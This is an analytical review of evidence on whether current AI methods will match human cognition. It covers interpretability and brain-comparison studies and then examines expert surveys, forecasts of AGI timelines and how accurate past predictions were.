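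In 2025 the group trained a transformer on the orbits of planets in millions of simulated solar systems, and it learned to predict future positions extremely accurately. The researchers then trained it further on a small sample of the forces acting on planets. If it had learned Newton's law, it should have extended the sample correctly, since the force between a planet of mass *m* and a star of mass *M* at distance *r* is

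*F* = *GmM*/*r*²,

where *G* is a constant. Instead, a program that searched for the simplest formula behind the model's predictions produced a complicated one with no physical meaning, and it produced different formulas for different samples of solar systems.

One reply is that the model could predict orbits without using forces. Johannes Kepler accurately described planetary orbits as ellipses in 1609, almost 80 years before Newton published his law of gravity. Anyone who knows the shape of an orbit and how the planet's speed varies along it can predict the planet's position without knowing about forces. The transformer may have learned something like Kepler's account, which would have given it no basis for predicting forces when the researchers trained it on them.

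Ziming Liu and colleagues supported this reply in early 2026 by changing the training. When they had the transformer predict positions as continuous quantities and added noise to its input, it learned to fit ellipses. When they also limited its input to the most recent positions, so that it couldn't fit a curve to a long history, they found representations of Newtonian force inside it. Transformers can therefore learn the law, but people who already knew physics chose the restrictions, and it is unclear who would choose them in a field where nobody knows the law yet.

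Vafa's group also retested Othello networks by training them further to reconstruct the board. Incorrect reconstructions often still allowed the same legal next moves as the true board. This doesn't contradict Li's intervention, since a network can use a representation of the board for one purpose and rely on something cruder when it learns a new task. A successful intervention shows that a network uses a piece of information in the cases tested, but not that it will use it elsewhere.

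### Comparing models with brains

Some researchers compare a network's activity with a brain's directly. A typical study of language works like this:

1. People read sentences in a scanner, which records the response of thousands of small patches of brain.
2. A language model processes the same sentences, and researchers record the activity of one layer.
3. Using most of the sentences, they fit a weighted sum of the model's activity to each patch's response.
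4. They use these weights to predict the responses to the remaining sentences.
5. They divide the correlation between predicted and real responses by a noise ceiling, an estimate of the best correlation that the noisy recordings allow.

If the predictions correlate with the recordings at 0.30 and the ceiling is 0.32, the score is 94%. In 2021 Martin Schrimpf and colleagues tested 43 language models this way. The best scored close to 100% on one set of recordings but much lower on others. Models that were better at predicting the next word tended to score higher.

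A 2024 study by Ebrahim Feghhi, Nima Hadidi and colleagues weakened the most impressive result. When test and training sentences come from the same passages, a program can score well just by predicting similar brain responses to sentences read at about the same time. They found that this trivial method beat the language models. When the test and training sentences came from separate passages, most of a model's score on the best-known recordings came from sentence length, position in the passage and the meanings of individual words, and only a small part came from how the words fitted together.

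Jeffrey Bowers and colleagues had already made a more general criticism in 2022, mainly about models of vision. They argue that a network can predict brain activity well without sharing the brain's mechanism, because different properties tend to occur together in ordinary photographs. For example, cats have both a typical outline and typical fur. If a brain area responds to the outline and a network responds to the fur, their activity will be correlated across thousands of photographs. Detecting the difference requires an experiment that separates shape from texture. In 2018 Robert Geirhos and colleagues did this with pictures such as a cat's outline filled with elephant skin. When people's answers matched either the shape or the texture, they matched the shape 96% of the time, compared with 22% for a standard network.

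A probe without an intervention has the same weakness. Researchers can intervene to some extent by choosing what people see or read. In 2024 Greta Tuckute and colleagues used a language model to find new sentences that should strongly excite or suppress the brain's language areas. In new participants, the sentences chosen to excite these areas produced responses 86% above the baseline, and those chosen to suppress them produced responses 98% below it. That is a real prediction, but Bowers objects that the sentences chosen to excite were unusual and complex, and that many other theories would have predicted the same result.

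Defenders of network models reply that psychologists' older models often explain one set of experiments but can't process an ordinary photograph or sentence. A narrow task may also have many solutions, most of which would fail on the range of things people do. Bowers and colleagues accept that networks are worth studying, and want researchers to test them on the illusions, constancies and errors that psychologists have already documented. This seems the right standard for claiming that a network uses the same processes as people, though it is stricter than an engineer needs.

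A related claim is that networks become more alike as they improve. In 2024 Minyoung Huh and colleagues compared models trained only on pictures with models trained only on text, using about 1,000 captioned pictures. For each picture, they listed the ten others that the vision model represented most similarly, and the ten captions that the language model represented most similarly to that picture's caption. If the two models were unrelated, these lists would overlap by about 1%. The overlap was about 16% for the best pairs, and it was higher for more capable language models. Huh and colleagues suggest that all such models are approaching the same representation of the world.

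They acknowledge that 16% is far from complete agreement. Fabian Gröger and colleagues reported in 2026 that some measures of similarity rise just because networks get larger. They found that correcting for this removed much of the apparent convergence, although models still agreed about which items were closest to each other. Networks also share training methods and often data, so their convergence with each other doesn't show that they are converging with people. Even if a person and a model agree about which things are similar, they may use that information differently.

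### A shared workspace in Claude

According to global workspace theory, the brain contains many specialised processors that work in parallel without our awareness. A small amount of information enters a shared workspace, where all the processors can use it and we can report it. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) gives the circuits that adjust your posture as an example of unconscious processing, and a deliberate plan about where to go shopping as an example of what enters the workspace.

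Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, looked for something similar in Claude Sonnet 4.5. They began with the theory's usual sign of access, which is that a person can put the information into words. Let *h*(*l*, *t*) be the model's activity at layer *l* and position *t* in a text. For each layer, they calculated

J(*l*) = average of ∂*h*(final, *t*′) / ∂*h*(*l*, *t*),

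where *t*′ is the same position or a later one, and the average covers all such pairs of positions in 1,000 texts. It measures how a tiny change at layer *l* would typically affect the model's final layer, and so which words it would become more likely to produce. Averaging matters because it picks out what the model is generally ready to say, rather than what happened to affect one sentence. The result is a list of words for each point in the model's processing.

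These words often appeared in neither the question nor the answer. When the researchers told the model to work out 3² − 2 while writing an unrelated sentence, the list included 9 and then 7. They also gave the model a Spanish passage and replaced its internal representation of "Spanish" with the one for "French". When they asked which language the passage was in, the model answered French, and it gave "Bonjour" as the word for hello. But when it only had to continue the passage, it kept writing in Spanish. Suppressing all the strongest representations of this kind left the model fluent but impaired its multi-step reasoning.

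Because the researchers intervened, these results are better evidence than a correlation with a brain scan. Nanda has also replicated the core findings on Qwen 3.6 27B, a publicly available Chinese model, so they aren't unique to Claude. The findings suggest that a network can develop a division between flexible and automatic processing without anyone designing it, similar to the division the theory describes in people.

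This evidence doesn't establish that Claude has the workspace that global workspace theory describes. Gurnee and colleagues found no clearly separate processors competing for access, and no equivalent of the loops of activity that sustain a thought in the brain. In people, information enters the workspace in a sudden, all-or-nothing way called ignition. Later tests found something similar in Claude, but Dehaene and Naccache, who helped develop the theory, think ignition has not yet been fully demonstrated there. They also estimate that Claude's space holds about six separate ideas, compared with three or four items in human working memory.

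In the same set of commentaries, Patrick Butlin, Robert Long and two colleagues raise a more basic doubt. They accept that some of the model's representations are unusually available for reasoning and report, but are not yet convinced that these form one connected system. The method selects representations that affect what the model later says, so we should expect many of them to be influential even if each worked through a separate mechanism. To show that there is one system, researchers would need to find a shared mechanism that controls what enters the system and passes its contents on.

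The finding also leaves open whether the model is conscious. Gurnee and colleagues take no position, and Butlin and Long remain very uncertain. Nanda points out that the method shows what information the model is holding but little about how the model calculates it, which is a more important limit for the question of process match. A list showing 9 and then 7 would look the same whether the model had worked out the square or remembered it.

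### Which of Marr's levels this evidence reaches

At the computational level, testing a system's behaviour is usually a more direct way to find out what it can do than studying its internals. But knowing the mechanism can help researchers choose which tests to run. If a model adds by combining an estimate with an exact last digit, a large enough error in the estimate should make the answer wrong by a multiple of ten. For 36 + 59, it might answer 85 or 105. A child who forgets to carry would answer 85, but not 105. Researchers could look for errors in both directions across many sums that a model sometimes gets wrong, and check whether changing its approximate features moves the answer by ten.

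Evidence from inside models is most useful at the algorithmic level. For a single task and a stated level of detail, it could settle whether a model carries digits, uses a board or looks up a stored answer. It can more easily rule out a claimed match with people than establish one, because a single essential step that people use and the model doesn't is enough to rule it out. Establishing a match would require an equally detailed account of what people do. Nobody has such an account for most thinking, and better tools for studying models won't provide the missing measurements of people.

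At the implementation level, researchers can settle how a particular network's neurons carry out a step by looking inside it. Dehaene and Naccache note, for example, that the workspace-like representations in Claude are spread over ordinary units, while their theory predicts that the brain uses special neurons with long connections. They consider this difference largely irrelevant to whether a machine can do the same kind of processing.

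This evidence can't settle whether the present trend will lead to systems that match all human cognition. A circuit found in Claude 3.5 Haiku may be absent from a model released two years later. In the orbit experiments, a change in training produced a different internal account of the same planets. If a model can't do something, researchers may be able to identify the missing step, but they would have to train another model to find out whether it could learn that step.

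## Expert surveys, forecasts and their record

AI researchers know things that published tests don't show, such as how many promising ideas have failed and how new models behave before release. Their opinions are therefore some evidence about whether the present trend will produce human-level systems. The strength of that evidence depends on the exact question asked, what the experts stand to gain and how accurate earlier forecasts were.

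### Whether current methods are enough

For its report *Future of AI Research*, the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI, 2025), a scientific society, surveyed 475 people, of whom 67% were mainly academics, 19% worked in corporate research and about a fifth were students. The figure that sceptics quote most is the 76% who said it was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" that "scaling up current AI approaches" would yield AGI.

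The Decoder's headline, *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI*, refers only to language models. The survey question covered every current approach, so the answers were more sceptical than the headline suggests. However, probably far fewer than 475 people answered it, because respondents chose which topics to answer questions on. About 55% chose reasoning, and 31% chose embodied AI (robots and other systems that act in the physical world).

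The 76% of respondents were judging the present trend, not whether a machine could ever match people. According to the report's chapter on embodied AI, there is so far no intrinsic obstacle to agents with human-level performance. It is also unclear what respondents counted as scaling. AAAI prepared the report between summer 2024 and spring 2025, just as developers began using reinforcement learning to make models reason at length, and respondents might have disagreed about whether that was scaling or a new idea.

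A smaller but much newer survey suggests that researchers can doubt current methods and still expect AGI soon. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports that in October 2026 the publication Cybernews questioned 103 researchers about AGI. It defined AGI as a system that does a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person, including tasks unlike those in its training. About 22% thought AGI already existed, another 44% expected it within five years, and 4% thought it impossible. Yet 52% thought it would take a fundamental breakthrough. At least 18% must therefore have thought both that AGI requires a breakthrough and that it already exists or will within five years. With 103 respondents, these percentages are rough.

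### How wording moves the date

The research group AI Impacts has run the longest series of large surveys. In December 2024 it wrote to 19,874 addresses of researchers who had published at leading AI conferences or in a leading journal the year before. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), 2,052 people (about 10%) replied, and 1,580 remained after the group removed those it had invited by mistake. AI Impacts thinks its sample has too few people from the leading companies, which now publish less. It released the results only in September 2026, and the answers predate almost all reasoning models.

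AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) defines "high-level machine intelligence", the subject of the main question, as the point when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. In the 2016 survey, researchers gave this a 50% chance of happening by 2061. That date moved to 2059 in the 2022 survey, 2047 in the 2023 survey and 2042 in the latest one.

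Other participants estimated when every occupation would be fully automatable, meaning that machines could do it better and more cheaply than people. Their 50% date was 2098. This is very odd, because an occupation consists of tasks. If machines can do every task by 2042, it is hard to see which occupation would take another 56 years to become automatable. Discussing a similar gap in 2023, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz wondered in *AI Impacts Survey* whether researchers really expected society to have such machines for generations without much happening.

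Each participant saw only one of the questions, so nobody had to reconcile the two dates. The occupations question also came after others about particular jobs, such as surgeon, which may have reminded people of jobs that are hard to automate. Some may have been thinking about when employers would actually replace workers, although both questions were about feasibility. AI Impacts doesn't know why the gap is so large. At least one of the two dates must be a poor guide to what researchers would believe after thinking about both.

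The form of the question also affects the estimates. AI Impacts asks some people for the years in which the chance reaches 10%, 50% and 90%, and asks others for the chance at fixed dates. Sarma and colleagues report that such differences in framing can move an estimate by 10 to 15 years under the same definition.

*How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) explains that combining the answers requires judgement. Analysts fit a smooth probability curve to each person's three points and then merge the curves, and the way they merge them can change the result. Suppose three people put the chance of AGI by 2040 at 90%, 40% and 35%. The average is 55%, which puts the 50% date before 2040, but the median is 40%, which puts it after.

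### A panel that forecasts its own opinion

The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys AI experts, members of the public and "superforecasters". According to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), most of the superforecasters had finished in the top 2% for accuracy in a forecasting tournament funded by US intelligence.

In April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked experts and superforecasters how likely it was that, before 2100, more than half the panel would agree that AGI exists, and in what year this would happen if it did. To count as AGI, a commercial system had to outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. In *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median expert gave an 80% probability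 and, if it happens, the year 2050. Superforecasters gave 80% and 2047.

Leaving out the condition overstates the experts' chance of AGI by 2050. An expert who gave the median answers thinks there is an 80% chance that the condition holds and, if it does, a 50% chance of AGI by 2050, which makes the overall chance 40%. The overall chance reaches 50% when the conditional chance reaches 62.5%, in roughly 2057 if the conditional chance rises steadily from 50% in 2050 to 75% in 2065. A footnote to the same results also defines AGI differently, as beating the *top* human performance on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks, so a reader can't be certain which standard each panellist had in mind.

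An expert's forecast of how a panel will judge AI progress can differ from their forecast of the progress itself. *Introducing LEAP*, an earlier summary of the panel's results, stated that the average expert saw a 23% chance of "rapid" progress by 2030, including prize-worthy novels and new cures for cancer. A reader objected that this misreported the answers. The panellists had estimated what share of the panel would later choose each scenario as the best description. Someone who was sure that progress would be slow could still expect 23% of the panel to choose "rapid".

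Metaculus, a website where volunteers make forecasts, uses a list of tests rather than a vote to decide whether an AI counts as general. A "weakly general" AI has to pass a Turing test, do well at SAT mathematics and a language puzzle, and explore an old Atari game within 100 hours of play. A stricter question also requires a robot that can assemble a model car. Forecasters moved the stricter date from decades away to about 2031 by early 2025, then to 2033 a year later. In July 2026 it was October 2032, and the weaker date was August 2028. The weaker date depends partly on whether anyone runs the tests, because the Turing-test contest named in the question has stopped.

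*Future progress in artificial intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2025), a paper from a decade earlier, describes a survey of 170 experts in 2012 and 2013.

| Survey | What has to happen | 50% date |
|---|---|---|
| Müller and Bostrom, 2012–13 | Machines do most professions as well as a typical person | 2040–2050 |
| AI Impacts, 2024 | Machines do every task better and more cheaply | 2042 |
| AI Impacts, 2024 | Every occupation is fully automatable | 2098 |
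| Forecasting Research Institute, 2026 | Most of the panel agrees that AGI exists | 2050, if before 2100 |
| Metaculus, July 2026 | One system passes the four stricter tests | 2032 |

The experts of 2012 gave much the same dates as those of 2024, but for an easier target.

### What individuals expect, and why

Hassabis has quickly brought forward his forecast for AGI. In December 2025 he put it five to ten years away, by May 2026 he suggested about 2030, and in October he said 2028 or 2029, Tom's Guide reports. He has grown more confident partly because of agents, which use tools and carry out multi-step tasks. He still considers continual learning and memory unsolved, so his forecast depends on researchers solving them soon. He has also acknowledged that he meant some of his urgent language to make governments and economists take AGI seriously, which makes his statements harder to use as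 forecasts.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, predicted in early 2025 that AI would be better than almost all humans at almost all things by 2026 or 2027, according to Gizmodo's *Big Tech Says Superintelligent AI Is in Sight. The Average Expert Disagrees*. He argued mostly from the rate of improvement, saying that models had gone from about a school pupil's level to a graduate student's in a few years. He saw no strong reason for this progress to stop, though he accepted that a shortage of data or chips could halt it. Hassabis and Amodei lead organisations that spend enormous sums on the expectation that they are right, and Anthropic has to persuade investors to share that expectation.

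Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project base their forecasts more on AI speeding up its own development. They expect AI to automate programming first, then the rest of AI research, which would speed up progress in everything else. Kokotajlo has less obvious reason to exaggerate. When he left OpenAI in 2024, he refused to sign an agreement not to criticise it, although he expected this to cost his family most of its wealth. But his group's influence depends on people taking early dates seriously.

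LeCun thinks language models are the wrong kind of system. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, and he estimates that the optic nerves carry about two megabytes a second. The child has therefore taken in roughly 10¹⁴ bytes of visual data, about as much as all the text used to train a large model, and this data contains a great deal about the physical world that nobody writes down. LeCun has founded a company, AMI Labs, to build systems that learn to predict the consequences of actions in an abstract form, so he also has a commercial interest in his view.

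Another of LeCun's arguments has held up poorly. He reasoned that small errors build up over a long answer, as they do over the moves of a Tower of Hanoi puzzle with many disks. If one token in 1,000 were wrong, a 10,000-token answer would be right about once in 22,000 attempts. This calculation assumes that any error makes the final answer wrong, but reasoning models routinely write that much and reach the right answer because they can notice and correct mistakes.

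Marcus has argued since the 1990s that neural networks are reliable only on cases similar to their training data, and that general reasoning also needs explicit symbols and rules. In line with this view, he bet $2,000 against Brundage's $20,000 that, by the end of 2027, AI would not manage eight of the ten tasks they had chosen together. For those odds to be fair to Brundage, he needed to be about 91% confident of winning.

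Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI who later led Tesla's work on computer vision for self-driving, said in October 2025 that AGI was about a decade away. At Tesla he had seen impressive demonstrations years before there was a dependable product. Each step in reliability, from 90% to 99%, then to 99.9% and beyond, took about as much work as the one before. Like Hassabis, he also said that current agents lack continual learning. He thinks researchers can solve these problems, so he and Hassabis disagree mainly about how long it will take.

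Researchers' views also seem to vary with where they work. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) reports interviews with 25 leading researchers in August and September 2025. Academics were more sceptical of explosive growth than staff at the leading companies. This may be because company staff see unreleased models, because many of them own shares, or because people who expect AGI soon are more likely to take such jobs. Interviews can't separate these explanations.

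### Forecasts that have come due

In 1965 Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI, predicted that within 20 years machines would be able to do "any work a man can do". He and Allen Newell had earlier expected a computer to be world chess champion within ten years, but it took almost 40.

Dreyfus published his first attack on the field in the same year as Simon's prediction. He argued that early successes on simple problems wouldn't extend to hard ones, because people don't think by following explicit rules. He was right about the next 20 years, and largely right about hand-written rules. But he had also scorned chess programs, and one beat him in 1967. He had found real faults in one method, but later methods avoided many of them.

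In 2012 Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala collected 95 dated predictions of human-level AI going back to 1950. More than a third put it 15 to 25 years after the prediction, and experts' dates looked much like everyone else's. If people say "about 20 years" whatever the state of the technology, their dates carry very little information. The latest AI Impacts date, 18 years after the survey, falls in the same range. However, a date that is always 20 years away should get a year later every year, and the AI Impacts date has moved 19 years earlier since 2016.

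Forecasts of AI test scores have often been too cautious. In 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a researcher at Berkeley, hired professional forecasters to predict the best AI score on MATH, a set of competition problems, by June 2022. They expected about 13%, and the result was 50%. In a 2022 tournament, superforecasters put the chance of AI winning gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 at 2.3%, and experts put it at 8.6%. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025.

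The institute's 2026 panel may be repeating the mistake. When METR's best 80% time horizon was 1.5 hours, the median expert expected it to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year. Claude Mythos Preview reached 3.1 hours before the survey closed. The year-end forecast implied a doubling about every seven months, in line with METR's long-run trend. But the median expert did not expect eight hours until 2030, which implies that doubling would slow to once every two or three years after 2026. METR's data at the time of the survey showed no sign of such a slowdown, though the panel may have had other reasons to expect one.

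Forecasts about whole jobs have more often been too optimistic. In 2016 Hinton said that people should stop training radiologists because neural networks would do better within five years. Networks did become good at reading many kinds of scan, but hospitals still hire radiologists, who also choose scans, talk to doctors and deal with unusual cases. According to Gizmodo, Musk expected AI to be more intelligent than any single human by the end of 2025. At that time, the best system could complete 2.5% of the freelance projects in the Remote Labor Index.

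Sceptics have also made specific mistakes. In January 2022 LeCun said that a model trained only on text would never learn, for example, that an object on a table moves when someone pushes the table. ChatGPT could answer such questions within about a year. Marcus published *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall* in March 2022, a year before GPT-4. The errors he complained about, such as confident falsehoods, have persisted in every model since, though.

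These famous cases don't give an error rate, because people remember striking failures better than dull successes. But they suggest that forecasters underestimate AI on tests a program can mark and overestimate it on work that no test covers well, and a forecast about all human cognition includes both.

### Grading *AI 2027*

*AI 2027*, which Kokotajlo, Lifland and three others published in April 2025, is unusual because it is detailed enough to check against events. In its month-by-month scenario, AI automates programming by March 2027 and superintelligence follows by the end of that year. Not everyone who wrote it thought those dates were the most likely. Kokotajlo's median was 2028 and Lifland's was later. In Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions*, the blogger and co-author Scott Alexander gives a 25% chance that AI will be able to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs by 2027 and a 50% chance by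 2034.

In early 2026 the AI Futures Project graded its own predictions for 2025. It found that measurable quantities had moved at very roughly 65% of the predicted pace, while most of its qualitative predictions were on schedule. If everything continued at 65% of the predicted pace, counted from when the predictions were published, automated programming would arrive around March 2028 and superintelligence around mid-2029. Although the project was assessing itself, its finding that it had predicted overly fast progress is more credible than a finding in its favour would have been.

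One of the misses was partly due to a flawed benchmark. *AI 2027* predicted a score of 85% on SWE-bench Verified by mid-2025, and the best models scored about 75%. OpenAI later found flaws in the benchmark that made 85% almost impossible to reach through programming skill alone.

The scenario's grade for 2026 should be better. In it, AI speeds up a fictional company's algorithmic progress by half in early 2026 and triples it by January 2027. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast by autumn, which falls between those two figures, though METR measured something slightly different. By November the AI Futures Project had returned to its 2027 date. The hardest part of the scenario to believe was always the last year, when better programming turns into superhuman ability at everything, and events haven't tested that yet.

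### Why agreement adds less than it seems

Surveys, prediction markets and models based on computing power all show a shift to earlier dates. Sarma and colleagues argue that this agreement makes the shift a stronger signal, but the methods are not independent. The researchers surveyed and the forecasters on Metaculus have used the same chatbots and seen the same charts of computing power, and the forecasters can also read the surveys. Alexander cites METR's graph to support his dates. Chan and colleagues also extrapolate recent trends when they suggest that AI could automate months-long research projects by mid-2028. If METR's tasks turn out to be unrepresentative, all these forecasts will be wrong in the same direction.

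A standard formula shows how much this matters. If *n* forecasts each have a typical error of σ, and any two errors have a correlation of ρ, the typical error of their average is

σ · √[(1 + (*n* − 1)ρ) / *n*].

If 100 forecasters are each typically wrong by ten years and their errors are independent, their average is typically wrong by about one year. If their errors have a correlation of 0.5, the average is typically wrong by about seven years, no better than the average of two independent forecasters, and asking another thousand people would hardly help. Nobody knows the real correlation, because there is no known AGI date to check the forecasts against.

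The same applies to sceptics who agree because they learned from the same decades of failed predictions. Since people on each side rely largely on the same evidence, the number who hold a view adds little support for it.

Experts add more when they know something the charts don't contain. Karpathy's account of how long the last stages of self-driving took is new evidence about reliability, even though he is only one person. Company staff who have watched an unreleased model fail to learn from a month of work know more about continual learning than anyone extrapolating a benchmark. A median date leaves out this knowledge because it summarizes the years experts chose without their reasons.
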